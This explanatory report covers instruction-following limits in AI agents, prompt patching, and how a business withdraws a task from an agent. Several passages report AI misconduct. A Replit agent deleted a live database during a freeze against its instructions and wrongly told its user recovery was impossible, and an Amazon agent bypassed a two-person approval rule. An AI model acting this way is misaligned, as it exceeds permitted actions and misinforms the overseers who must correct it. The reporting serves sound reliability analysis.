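With eight rules, it was about 41%. GPT-5.5, the best model, followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once it had seven rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half with three rules or fewer. Scoring problems may have lowered some results. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, put fewer than half its answers in the required tags, so the software sometimes scored its reasoning as part of the answer.

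GPT-5.5 could include 500 required words in Arize's test but struggled with seven rules in Vasileva's, and the two tests used very different kinds of rules. A required word can go anywhere, and the model only has to write it once. Many of Vasileva's rules apply to the whole answer, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing an exact number of paragraphs. Compliance fell fastest for rules the model had to keep track of as it wrote, and hardly fell for rules that needed a single decision. A claim that a model can follow 50 or 500 instructions therefore means little unless it specifies the kind of instruction.

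In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under five structural rules, such as a word limit and an exact closing sentence, plus other rules that named words to include or avoid. The next table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 5, one of the newest models in any of these studies. The third column shows the expected results if each rule had stayed as reliable as in the ten-rule test and failures were independent.

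| Number of rules | Answers that followed every rule | Expected at constant reliability | Implied success rate per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 88.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 77.4% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | 59.9% | Below about 95% |

The extra rules were the easier kind, so the average success rate per rule should have risen if the longer list had no effect. The other four models also followed every rule in at most 2% of their answers when given 80 rules. Eliav's paper has not been peer reviewed, but software checks whether the answers follow the rules, which leaves little room for judgement.

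Most of a refund agent's rules are conditional. Of 40 rules, perhaps six apply to a given request. Following six rules is easier than following 40, but the model has to work out which six apply. *AGENTIF* (2025) comes closer to this situation because it tests models on instructions from real agent applications, which average 1,723 words and 11.9 requirements each. According to Kutomanov, even the best model in that study fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions. Current models would probably do better, but the result gives no reason to expect practical instructions to be easier than artificial ones.

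### Position and crowding

Moving an important rule to the top of the prompt, as engineers often do, is unlikely to make a model follow it more reliably if the prompt is short. Elder and colleagues found no consistent effect of position with up to ten rules, and Vasileva found almost none with up to 12. In IFScale, models broke rules in the last third of the list more often than those in the first third, but the difference was small for short lists. It was largest at 150 to 200 rules and shrank again beyond 300, when models missed rules throughout the list.

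The arrangement can still matter in longer lists. When Anand and Chattaraj sorted 20 rules by category and changed nothing else, Sonnet 4.6 followed 50% of them instead of 63%, while the two weaker models' results hardly changed. Eliav moved the whole list from the system prompt, where an operator puts standing instructions, to the user's message. With 160 rules, this helped two models, hurt two by up to 8.7 percentage points and made no clear difference to the fifth. An engineer can't predict whether such a change will help or hurt a model without testing it.

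Adding instructions can also make a model worse at the task itself. Most models in IFScale still wrote coherent reports, but o3 and o4-mini did not. At 500 required words, o3 wrote reports so short that about every third word had to come from the list. In Eliav's tests, when Gemini 3.5 Flash was given 40 or more rules as prose or as a table, it often returned only a fragment of what seemed to be its own check of the rules instead of an essay. Kutomanov describes a 2026 experiment by Mittal in which a requirement about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%.

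Every new rule also makes the prompt longer, so the effect of crowding is hard to isolate. Anand and Chattaraj padded the prompt without adding rules. Sonnet's compliance at 20 rules fell from 63% to 49%, but the two weaker models' compliance rose slightly. Eliav found that models made almost no mistakes when retrieving facts from up to about 64,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). A refund policy is far shorter than that, so length alone probably wouldn't stop a current model from finding a fact in it.

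### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software teams now keep instructions for coding agents in a repository file called AGENTS.md, which the agent reads at the start of each task. The file typically describes the project's layout, tools and conventions.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files such as AGENTS.md help agents complete real programming tasks. They ran four combinations of agent and model on 300 tasks from popular repositories and 138 from less well-known ones whose developers had written such files. Compared with having no file, files generated by a language model lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the first set and 2% on the second, while the developers' own files raised it by 2.4% on the second set. None of these differences was statistically significant. The generated files raised the cost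 of a task by 20% to 23%, and the developers' files raised it by up to 19%.

The files changed how the agents worked. When a file mentioned the package tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task on average, compared with fewer than 0.01 times otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. The extra work made the tasks more expensive without making success noticeably more likely. Most of the generated files included an overview of the repository, but agents with an overview found the relevant files no faster. A refund agent could likewise obey a new rule to check the courier feed twice, take longer over every request and still make the same mistakes.

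The study is limited to Python, which models already know well, and to one attempt per task by each agent. Its tests checked only whether the code worked, but a team may write an instruction file mainly to get code in its own style. Results on efficiency also differ. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study of Codex agents that found savings in time and tokens, but notes that the Codex study did not control for how the file reached the agent.

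An OpenAI team building a product with Codex gave up on using a single large instruction file, AGENTS.md. Lopopolo gives four reasons. The file took up space that the agent needed for the task, the code and the relevant documents, so the agent missed some constraints or pursued the wrong ones. So many rules were marked as important that the agent could not pick out the ones that mattered. Rules went out of date, and people stopped maintaining them. Finally, software could not easily check whether one long document was current and complete.

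The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to more detailed documents, which the agent opens when it needs them. Automated checks look for missing links and bad structure, and another agent regularly searches for outdated text. The error messages from the team's code checks also include instructions for fixing the problem, so the agent reads them only after breaking a rule. Lopopolo gives no measured comparison here either, but the account is useful because short experiments can't show how an instruction file ages over months.

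### When instructions help

An instruction is most valuable when it supplies a fact the model can't know or find. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days over Christmas, no model can apply the new limit until somebody states it. For coding agents, Gloaguen and colleagues similarly recommend limiting the file to requirements that the repository doesn't already document, such as unusual conventions, and testing it before adopting it. In the study by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, clearer task descriptions made computer-use agents more consistent by adding information about what counted as success.

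Rewriting a long list of rules can help weaker models. Anand and Chattaraj had Sonnet 4.6 group the rules by type, merge overlapping ones and state which took priority in a conflict. With 8 to 20 rules, the rewritten prompt raised GPT-5-mini's compliance by 11.0 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.3, but had no clear effect on Sonnet. Padding or sorting the original prompt gave GPT-5-mini almost none of that gain, so the improvement seems to come from the rewriting. At 20 rules, GPT-5-mini still broke about two-thirds of them.

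The shop would also have to read the rewritten prompt before using it, because the model could change the shop's policy by ranking "keep replies under 50 words" above "explain every refusal".

Another option is to correct the answer after the model has written it. Elder and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B produce five revised versions of each answer and choose the one that seemed to follow the most rules. With ten rules, this raised compliance from 66% to 70%. Compliance reached 75% when software that could check the rules exactly chose instead, which means that much of the possible gain depended on the checker. Vasileva found that self-correction or five attempts let models handle only one or two more rules before compliance collapsed. The refund agent could revise its messages this way, but not a payment it has already made.

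## When is another prompt patch worse than removal?

A prompt patch is an instruction that engineers add to stop a failure they have observed. The alternative is withdrawal, which for the invented shop means that clerks approve refunds again. Another patch is worse than withdrawal when it costs more than the shop can expect it to save. Its costs include testing, any failures it causes in cases that used to go well, and the time later staff spend working out whether they still need it. A new model can also make the patch useless. If the agent keeps running unsupervised in the meantime, its mistakes continue to cost money.

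The cost of longer runs is probably the smallest of these. In tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, model-written instruction files made coding tasks 20% to 23% more expensive. The same increase would add about two cents to each refund request, or $200 a month.

### New failures elsewhere

*HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that automatically revises an agent's harness in rounds. On simulated telecom support with Claude Sonnet 4.6, it added a "reminder" rule in each of five consecutive rounds. The sixth reminder cut compliance from 94.7% to 80.7%, because the rules now conflicted and tasks that used to pass became unstable. The system's check against such losses passed a task if either of two attempts succeeded, so a task whose chance of success had dropped from 100% to 70% would still pass 91% of the time.

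A one-sentence patch can make an agent less reliable. In *Insights Generator* (2026), an automatic patcher told an agent to write its best estimate instead of leaving a cell blank when it was unsure of a value, but some cells should have been blank. The test score fell from 0.80 to 0.58, and 12 of the 13 new failures showed the effect of this instruction. The patcher had written it without analyzing the previous round's runs. A refund agent told never to leave a customer without a decision might similarly stop referring doubtful claims to clerks.

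A prompt patch can cause a new failure. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes how the company's own service agent began recommending competitors' products. Staff added the rule "Never mention another company's product", and the agent became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to tools they already owned. Staff then replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while remaining a Salesforce employee. The company says this worked but gives no counts.

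Other changes to the harness have the same problem. *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026) reports that changes made for one type of programming task, such as reminders about elapsed time, can interfere with task types the agent handled earlier. In *EvoHarnessBench* (2026), the worst losses on earlier work ranged from 4.0% to 34.7%, depending on which part of the harness changed. That paper recommends measuring gains and losses separately, since an overall improvement can hide a lost ability.

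### Rules that nobody dares delete

In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) traced 247,694 instructions for coding agents through the histories of 1,867 repositories. The number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost in rewrites that removed at least 75% of a file. The 52 files that Chakrabarti followed through a first rewrite grew by 4.8% per change afterward, compared with 2.8% before.

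The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added it. They can't safely find out by removing one rule at a time, because if two rules prevent the same failure, each looks unnecessary while the other is in place. Testing every combination of the refund agent's 20 rules would take more than a million prompts.

The proposed remedy is to put a comment beside each instruction explaining why it is there, visible to whoever maintains the prompt but not to the model that follows it. In an experiment where models maintained prompts for 51 rounds, prompts without comments grew to about three times the size of the reference prompts, while those with comments ended only 1.4% larger. But both kinds satisfied just 44% of the hidden requirements, compared with about 86% for the reference prompts.

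Such shortcuts create extra work later, which engineers call technical debt. In *PromptDebt*, Aljohani and Do (2025) examined 998 code comments in which developers of language-model software admitted to technical debt. Prompts were the most common problem specific to language models, but they accounted for only 66 of the comments. The data is from January 2024, and developers can only admit to debt they have noticed, so the true share could be quite different.

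Prompts also grow for reasons other than patches. *Prompting in the Wild* (2024) found that developers changed prompts mostly when adding features and less often when fixing bugs. Still, *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) cites a survey of 99 practitioners in which 78% said they modified rules to correct an AI's errors, most often by adding a prohibition.

### Rework when the model changes

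Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested 60 requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice. When they moved a prompt to a later version of the same model, accuracy on a requirement fell in 22.9% of cases. Falls of more than 20% were almost twice as common for requirements the prompt left out. One update to GPT-4o, for instance, made its answers 48% less likely to be easy to skim.

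That supports writing requirements down, but Yang and colleagues call writing them all down an anti-pattern. Models followed 98.7% of requirements on average when given one at a time, while GPT-4o followed 85.0% when given 19. The models also reliably met 65.2% of the requirements in developers' existing prompts when the prompt omitted them. Yang and colleagues therefore suggest testing every requirement but stating only those the model doesn't meet by default. A program that chose which requirements to state shortened prompts by 41% to 45% and raised accuracy by 3.8%.

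These models are old, but someone has to repeat the selection at every update. *Promptware Engineering* (2025) also says prompts need revalidating whenever the model changes.

A newer model can make a patch unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recorded 118 failures by coding agents over six weeks in one personal repository. The rule text at one point grew to 3.5 times its original length. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi then replayed five old failures on Claude Sonnet 5.5, three times with the fix and three times without. The agent finished four of the tasks, and three of those failures never occurred, even without the fix. In the fourth task, the agent left outdated numbers in the documentation every time until a code check blocked it. On the older Sonnet 4.5, a written rule against inflated time estimates made no difference.

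Three runs are too few to show that a failure has gone for good, and only one of the three tests where the failure never occurred removed a written rule. But all 30 runs cost about $3.55 in total, so the shop could easily afford to retest its rules this way after each model change.

### Salesforce's infrastructure agent

In *How to Build Reliable AI Agents*, Sharma and Hegde describe an agent that Salesforce built to reduce wasted computing resources. In 86% of the company's containers (isolated units that run software), programs used less than 20% of the processor capacity they had requested. The agent had to find the setting that reserved this capacity for each service and propose a better value. But several systems could define the same setting, with exceptions for particular regions and environments, and the value that seemed to apply was often not the one in use.

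The first version gave a model the code repositories, usage data and instructions for finding the settings. It worked on simple repositories. In harder ones, the engineers kept finding exceptions and adding instructions and examples for them, until the prompt resembled "software written in English". Reliability did not improve meaningfully, and the agent still struggled with unfamiliar repositories. The team then divided the work among several agents, upgraded the models and added agents to review the results, but the same inputs could still produce different plans.

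Sharma and Hegde say their breakthrough came when they took the optimisation away from the model. One agent now works out how a repository is organised and describes it in a structured format. An integer linear programming solver then calculates the new settings. The solver is ordinary software that finds the best whole-number solution under given constraints, and it always gives the same answer to the same input. Another agent makes the changes, and automated builds and tests check them.

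This is Salesforce's own account, and the company sells agents. Sharma and Hegde say that reliability improved dramatically, but they don't give error rates from before or after, or say how many instructions they had added. They also made other changes, such as loading some instructions only when the agent needs them, so the solver may not account for all of the improvement. If the agent that reads the repository identifies the wrong setting, the solver can't correct the mistake and will calculate a precise value for the wrong setting every time.

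Even experienced engineers often had to investigate at length to find which setting was in force, so the environment was partly at fault. Patching failed because instructions that covered real exceptions in one repository did little for the next.

### The dispute over Agentforce

Around the end of 2025, the technology news outlet The Information reported that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce, the platform on which customers build their own agents, sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models* quotes Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice-president of product marketing: "We all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago." She blamed the models' randomness and their tendency to ignore instructions.

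According to a second-hand account in a blog by Cygnus Alpha, Muralidhar Krishnaprasad, Salesforce's chief technology officer, acknowledged that models start omitting instructions when they are given more than eight. The blog also reports that Vivint, a home-security company with 2.5 million customers, told its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every interaction, but that the agent sometimes sent none and nothing recorded an error.

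Salesforce denies that it is retreating from language models. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that the models are remarkable but not enough on their own, because their reasoning can become less consistent as a process gets more complex. He said that 90% consistency is not acceptable in finance or health care. The company therefore combines models with fixed rules, which it expects to loosen as agents prove reliable.

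The two sides seem to differ more in tone than in substance, since both accept that models sometimes fail to follow a process and that fixed rules should govern the steps that must happen. Neither gives the number of surveys Vivint's agent missed. The limit of eight instructions can't be general, because the number a model can follow depends heavily on their type. The survey is a good example of where not to patch the prompt. Sending it after every conversation takes no judgement, so a few lines of code could do it each time, whereas another instruction would only repeat one the agent already had.

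### Instructions and enforced limits

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit deleted a live database despite its instructions, and no software limit stopped it. Fortune (2025) reports that Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the agent during a freeze on all changes, and that its instructions were not to proceed without human approval. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself.

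Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the development database from the live one, which he said would "prevent this categorically", according to The Stack. A prompt patch would instead have stated the freeze more firmly. Replit's documentation now says that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it.

Engineers still have to look for other routes to the same harm. On Replit, if the agent deletes a column from the development database, publishing the change deletes it from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe an Amazon agent that inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed a rule requiring two people to sign off changes, and took a cloud service offline for about 13 hours.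 After studying 695 incidents, they conclude that what people can stop or undo depends on both the model and how a company deploys the agent.

Code also needs testing. The guard in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's repository missed a destructive command when extra options came before the part it checked for. It also blocked a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command.

### Counting what a patch fixes and breaks

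Before testing a patch, the shop should write down which failure it targets and what else it might affect. The system in *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) records both for each change, then replays the target failure and a set of earlier successful decisions. This can expose a bad patch with little effort.

A patch that passes the replay still needs a test on new requests, say 400. The shop runs the agent on them with and without the patch, and clerks judge only the requests where the two decisions differ. If the patch has no overall effect, each difference is as likely to be a fix as a break.

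Suppose the patch fixes five requests and breaks four. Nine coin tosses give at least five heads half the time, so this result is no evidence of a gain. The next table shows how many fixes the shop needs before the chance of doing that well by luck drops below 5%.

| Requests the patch breaks | Fixes needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 12 |

An agent with a 3% error rate makes about 12 mistakes in 400 requests, so a patch that breaks four would have to fix all 12 to pass. At a 1% error rate, the agent makes only about four mistakes, and even a patch that fixed them all and broke nothing would not pass. The better the agent is, the more requests the shop needs to test a patch. Even at 3%, a patch that removes a third of the mistakes and breaks nothing has only a 37% chance of passing with 400 requests. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 670 requests.

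An erratic agent seems to fix some requests and break others even without a patch. If it errs at random on 3% of requests and the shop runs it twice on the same 400, the second run will correct about 12 mistakes and make about 12 new ones. Running each version several times reduces this noise. The shop should also compare the agent with the version from before the first patch, because in HarnessX small losses built up that no single check detected. Counting fixes and breaks also ignores how serious each one is, so a clerk should look at the sums involved.

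As with models, testing several patches makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten patches are all useless, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends treating harness changes like code changes in a safety-critical system, which includes trying them on a small share of live traffic and keeping a way to reverse them.

### A budget for patches

Let q be the chance that the next patch makes the agent fit to run alone, V the saving if it does, and K the cost of writing and testing it. Another patch is worth trying only if:

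qV > K

With a 3% error rate and a clerk approving every decision, the refund agent costs $3.40 per request. If patching cut the error rate to 0.5%, the agent could run alone with a weekly audit for $1.45 per request. That would save $19,500 a month, or $58,500 if the patch stayed useful for the three months until the next model change. Suppose the engineer's time costs $800 per patch. Two clerks must also judge all 400 requests to measure the remaining error rate, which costs $3,200, so K is $4,000.

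Each failed patch lowers the chance that the next one will work. Suppose the shop starts by thinking there is a one-in-four chance that instructions can solve the problem at all, and that if they can, each patch has a one-in-two chance of solving it.

| Failed patches so far | Chance that the next one works | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | $7,310 |
| 1 | 7.1% | $4,180 |
| 2 | 3.8% | $2,250 |

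The shop should therefore try a second patch if the first fails, but not a third. This assumes that clerks are already approving the agent's decisions. If the agent still runs unsupervised, a week of patching costs $6,200 more than it would with supervision. That raises K to $10,200, more than even the first patch is likely to save, so the shop should bring back the clerks before it starts patching.

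The one-in-four figure is a guess, and people will be tempted to raise it after each failure, so the shop should set this budget in advance, as it does for repairs to the environment. It should stop patching early if the agent repeats the mistake with the patch in its prompt, and it should delete any patch that fails its test.

### When a patch is right

A patch is usually right when the model lacked a fact. The shop can check this by again giving a recently hired clerk the packet and the written policy. If the clerk also gets the case wrong, a patch has a far higher than 12.5% chance of working, and adding one sentence may well be the cheapest repair. If the clerk gets it right, the patch would only repeat what the model had already been given.

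Rules for special circumstances are the most likely to need stating in the prompt. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements left out of the prompt, but only 22.9% of the omitted requirements that applied under certain conditions. A patch can also replace a rule that is too broad, as in Salesforce's service agent, or serve as a stopgap while engineers build an enforced limit.

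Adding one more fact to an instruction file may do little harm to the rules already there. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites an experiment with 1,650 coding sessions in which the file's length had no significant effect on how well agents followed it. The study recommends recording which model version made a rule necessary and setting a date to retest it, so that the team can delete the rule once the agent no longer needs it.

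## How is a task withdrawn, and what takes its place?

Once the invented shop has used up its budgets for repairs and patches, it has to take refund decisions away from the agent. Customers still send 10,000 requests a month, so the shop needs another way to decide them. The best replacement depends on how the agent failed. The shop also has to deal with refunds the agent has started but not finished and mistakes nobody has found yet.

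### Choosing a replacement

| Replacement | When it suits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code | The steps are always the same, but the model skips or varies them | The code repeats one mistake on every similar request |
| Human approval | Most proposals are right, and a reviewer can spot the wrong ones | Reviewers stop checking |
| A narrower set of cases | Errors cluster in requests that software can recognise | The sorting rule lets difficult requests through |
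| Drafts only | The agent gathers facts well but decides badly | A poor draft misleads the clerk |
| No automation | The agent errs on every kind of request, and reviewers miss too many errors | Clerks make mistakes too, and customers wait longer |

In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes moving a small task from a model to code. Engineers at Imprint, where he works, posted proposed code changes in a chat channel for colleagues to review. People often forgot to mark changes that had gone through, so Larson had a model check each change's status and add the mark. The model was usually right, but it sometimes marked changes that were still waiting, and then nobody reviewed them. These errors made the marks useless for deciding what to review.

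Larson's team then made it possible to switch any workflow from the model to a script by changing its configuration. The script can still call a model for a step that needs judgement. The team starts every workflow with a model and rewrites it as code only if the model proves too unreliable or too slow. Larson gives no error rates, but code is the obvious choice for looking up a status, which takes no judgement. Salesforce gave its optimisation to a solver for much the same reason.

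Code can make silent errors too. In *Making Agents More Consistent*, Weber and Taneja (2026) used fixed query templates in place of models that wrote database queries. A small model only had to choose the template and fill in the details, or decline the question. The system accepted 39 of 40 reworded questions and got one of those wrong (2.6%; 95% interval, 0.5% to 13.2%). Asked how many "product-category" support tickets staff had resolved, it searched for a category called "product-category" instead of "product" and returned 0, when the answer was 19. Of 80 questions the researchers wrote to test its limits, it accepted 50 and got 13 of those wrong.

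Most of those mistakes were in the details. In a further test, the model chose the right template in all 456 decisions, but whenever the end date should have been the first day of the next month, it gave the last day of the current month. If the shop's code made a similar mistake with the return period, it would refuse every customer who sent goods back on the last day. One correction would fix the code for all later requests, but someone would have to notice the mistake first.

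Somebody also has to maintain the code. The position paper *Not All Problems Are Nails, Not All Tools Should Be Hammers* (Rytilahti, Puhtila and colleagues, 2026) notes that people without technical training now build software by prompting a model, and may be able to judge only the final output. A manager in that position can recognise a wrong refund but can't repair the script behind it, so having a person approve refunds may be the safer replacement.

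Narrowing the set of cases works if the shop has a reliable way to separate easy cases from hard ones. Suppose 60% of requests are returns of unopened goods, and the agent gets 0.4% of those wrong and 6.9% of the rest, or 3% overall. If the agent keeps handling unopened returns and clerks decide everything else, the average cost is $3.29 per request, including the weekly audit of the agent's decisions. Having clerks approve every proposal costs slightly more, at $3.40. But if reviewers caught only 35% of errors instead of 70%, approval would cost $5.50, while the cost of splitting the requests would not change.

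With drafts only, the agent gathers the facts into a summary and the clerk makes the decision. Unlike approval, this gives the clerk no recommendation to accept without checking. This arrangement would suit a model like JEV, which answered almost perfectly when asked for single facts but often applied the wrong rule. If the summary saves the clerk a quarter of the time, each request costs $5.10, compared with $6.00 for a clerk working alone. But if omissions in the summaries raised the clerk's error rate from 1% to 1.5%, the cost would rise to $6.10.

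### Coverage withdrawal

Weber and Taneja also propose a way to take back part of a task immediately. In their design, an agent keeps several versions of each skill, from a fast script to a slow model that reasons through every request. Each version has a coverage predicate, a rule defining which requests it may handle. A request goes to the fastest version that accepts it, and the slowest version accepts everything.

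Coverage withdrawal means narrowing or cancelling the rule that determines which requests a version may handle. Requests the rule no longer allows go to the next slower version, which is already running, so engineers don't have to rebuild anything. The trigger can be a blocked action, a lasting disagreement with the slower version in shadow runs, a change in how often the rule accepts requests, or a person's decision to revoke permission.

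As in *The Digital Apprentice*, a person must authorise every increase in autonomy, but nobody has to authorise a reduction. In the shop, the agent would be the faster version and the clerks the slower one. If fraudsters found a way to get damage claims approved, a night-shift supervisor could remove those claims from the agent's rule without waiting for an engineer or a manager. The agent would keep handling unopened goods. Anyone who can withdraw work can also flood the clerks with it, so a manager should review each withdrawal soon afterwards.

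A new version can't take any requests until software confirms that the slower version behind it still works with its model, instructions and tools. Weber and Taneja expect the slower version to keep working because it handles whatever the faster one declines. They acknowledge that this protection weakens as a skill gains more versions, since the ones in between take most of the declined requests.

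Their experiments measured consistency, accuracy and cost, but did not test withdrawing a task. The slower version may not be more accurate. On the queries they tested, the templates were at least nearly as accurate as the models they replaced and far more consistent. An engineer should therefore check that the fallback handles the failing requests better before sending them to it.

### Carrying out the withdrawal

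The shop should first arrange for new requests to go elsewhere, then revoke the agent's permission to pay or refuse. It should do this in the payment tool, because an agent told not to pay can still pay. Replacing the model with a script doesn't remove the permission either. In Larson's system, a script has the same access as the model it replaces, and can start another model with full access to the tools. The shop can test the change by attempting a small refund with the agent's credentials. It should also look for scheduled jobs that might retry an old payment.

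Some requests will be only partly complete when the task is withdrawn. A clerk who takes over a conversation needs the whole transcript so that the customer doesn't have to start again. Decisions that have not yet taken effect should stay on hold until someone checks them. At a 3% error rate, a day's 330 decisions contain about ten mistakes. Reviewing all 330 decisions costs about $500, and catching 70% of the mistakes prevents losses of about $1,400.

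The agent may also have promised refunds that it hasn't paid. The news site SAN reports that Air Canada removed its chatbot soon after losing the case about the invented refund policy, but the airline still had to pay the customer. The shop should search the agent's messages for similar promises and have each one reviewed by someone with the authority to honour it.

Finding past mistakes takes longer. The shop should go back at least to the last audit the agent passed, and further if the logs show that the fault began earlier. The cost of finding each mistake depends heavily on which decisions the shop rechecks first. Suppose the agent refuses 1,000 of the 10,000 requests each month, and half of its 300 mistakes are wrong refusals. Then 15% of refusals are wrong, compared with 1.7% of approvals. If a clerk's recheck costs $4 per request, finding each mistake costs about $27 among refusals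 and $240 among approvals.

Wrong refusals are also easier to correct than wrong payments, so the shop should recheck every refusal from the affected period, but only approvals that share the known fault. It should then undo the effects of each mistake, such as a fraud warning on the customer's record that could lead to another refusal.

When errors are common, it makes sense to check everything. SAN reports that after the technology site CNET admitted to publishing articles written with AI, its editors reviewed all of them and found incorrect information in more than half. Sports Illustrated took the simpler course of deleting the articles it had published under an invented author's name, but a shop can't do that with a refusal a customer has already received.

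Old instructions can cause trouble after the agent loses its authority. If the agent still writes drafts, a line about approving refunds under $100 may lead it to tell customers that their money is on its way. The shop should delete that line, remove patches for decisions the agent no longer makes, and correct any help page that promises an answer within minutes. It should keep a copy of the old instructions, the logs and the saved packets, because it will need them to investigate mistakes and test a replacement.

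On the day it withdraws the task, the shop should set the conditions for giving it back to a model, before anyone has a new model to promote. If the shop repeated the 1,600-request test every month for a year, an agent at the 1.07% threshold would have about a 43% chance of passing at least once. The shop should therefore retest only after a change that could plausibly fix the fault, such as a new model or a repaired courier feed.

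If the agent passes a test on new requests, a person can restore its authority for one task class at a time, starting with small refunds. The audits and the demotion rule should apply from the first day.

### Apple's news summaries and Starbucks' stock counts

Apple uses a language model to summarize notifications on its phones. It withdrew the model from one class of notifications and later restored it. In December 2024, a summary of a BBC headline falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, who was facing a murder charge, had shot himself. Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, noted another summary that falsely reported the arrest of Israel's prime minister and argued that headline summaries need human review.

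The BBC complained that month. According to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple responded in January by promising to make the role of AI clearer. After further criticism, it disabled the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Apple told Silicon Republic (2025) that they would be "temporarily unavailable" while it worked on improvements. It was reasonable to treat news separately, because a wrong summary of a news alert can mislead many readers under a news organisation's name.

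MacDailyNews' *Apple reintroduces Apple Intelligence Notification Summaries for News apps* (2025) dates the return of news summaries to July 2025, in test versions of Apple's software. According to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, users could choose whether to turn the summaries on, saw a red warning that summarizing might change a headline's meaning, and could report problems. These measures make errors easier to recognise, but they don't make the model more accurate. The warning also leaves readers to check the summary against the full article, which the summary was meant to save them from reading. A measured error rate on news alerts would be better evidence that the feature was ready to return.

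In May 2026, Starbucks withdrew a tool that counted stock by scanning shelves with a camera and laser sensors. Some headlines called it an AI agent, but the supplier's description quoted by Gizmodo mentions computer vision and augmented reality, not a language model. The case is therefore weak evidence about the reliability of language models, but it does show what a large withdrawal involves.

The supplier, NomadGo, reported 99% accuracy in controlled tests. GeekWire, summarising a Fast Company investigation, reports that problems began soon after Starbucks introduced the tool in 11,300 stores. Reflections from refrigerators doubled milk counts, and poor Wi-Fi wiped out counts halfway through. Retraining the tool on new packaging could take up to six weeks. A shift supervisor told Rogelberg (2026, *Starbucks quietly retired its AI agent just months after deployment*) that accuracy got worse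 over time, and that when a count was too high, too little stock was delivered to the store.

Starbucks' own accounts of the tool differ. In February the company said the tool had improved product availability. When it retired the tool, it told Cunningham of Reuters (2026) that it wanted to standardise counting across stores. Later it told GeekWire that the tool "fell short". Without a published error rate, we can't tell how much accuracy mattered to the decision.

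The return to manual counting was probably easier because employees had never stopped counting other kinds of stock by hand, though they did have to remove the tool's tracking codes from the shelves. The timing was riskier, because stores seem to have relied for about six weeks on a tool whose supplier had lost the people best able to fix it. Starbucks notified NomadGo on 3 April but didn't retire the tool in stores until 18 May. Within days of the first notice, NomadGo laid off the technical team that managed the Starbucks integration.

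It is hard to say how common such withdrawals are. ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service* reports that 74% of companies in Sinch's survey had shut down or rolled back an agent, as had 81% of those that described their safeguards as fully mature. Sinch says those companies notice failures sooner. That may be right, but they may also run more agents, or have improved their safeguards after a failure. Sinch is a vendor, so its explanation needs independent evidence. The most common main reason for a withdrawal was concern about exposing customer data (31%), ahead of false statements or damage to the brand (22%).

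### When people can't take the work back

Most plans for withdrawal assume that people can resume the work. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that assumption may be wrong in automated factories and aircraft. People lose skills they don't use, so an operator who has spent months watching a machine may be out of practice when it fails. The operator also needs more skill than usual then, because something has gone wrong. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned while running it by hand, but their successors never had that experience.

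The invented shop's clerks face the same problem. After the agent has decided most requests for a year, experienced clerks may have left, and their replacements may have seen only the unusual requests that the agent referred. Bainbridge suggested giving operators manual control for a short period in every shift, or practice on a simulator. The shop's weekly audit can provide regular practice if clerks decide each request before seeing the agent's answer. New staff can use the saved packets as a simulator.

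To take a task back, a shop needs enough staff as well as staff who are in practice. If deciding a request takes eight minutes and a clerk works 160 hours a month, the shop needs eight or nine clerks to decide all 10,000 requests. If it has kept only two, they can decide 2,400 a month, and the queue grows by 7,600. Even if they only approve the agent's proposals, at three minutes each, they can handle 6,400. The shop's cheapest safe option may therefore be unavailable until it hires more people.

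Before the shop cuts clerks, it should decide how many it would need to take the task back, and it should rehearse the handover. It also needs a plan for handling claims while it hires. For example, ordinary code could approve very small refunds for customers with no earlier claims, leaving the clerks to handle the rest. The shop would pay some refunds it doesn't owe, but it could calculate and cap that loss in advance.

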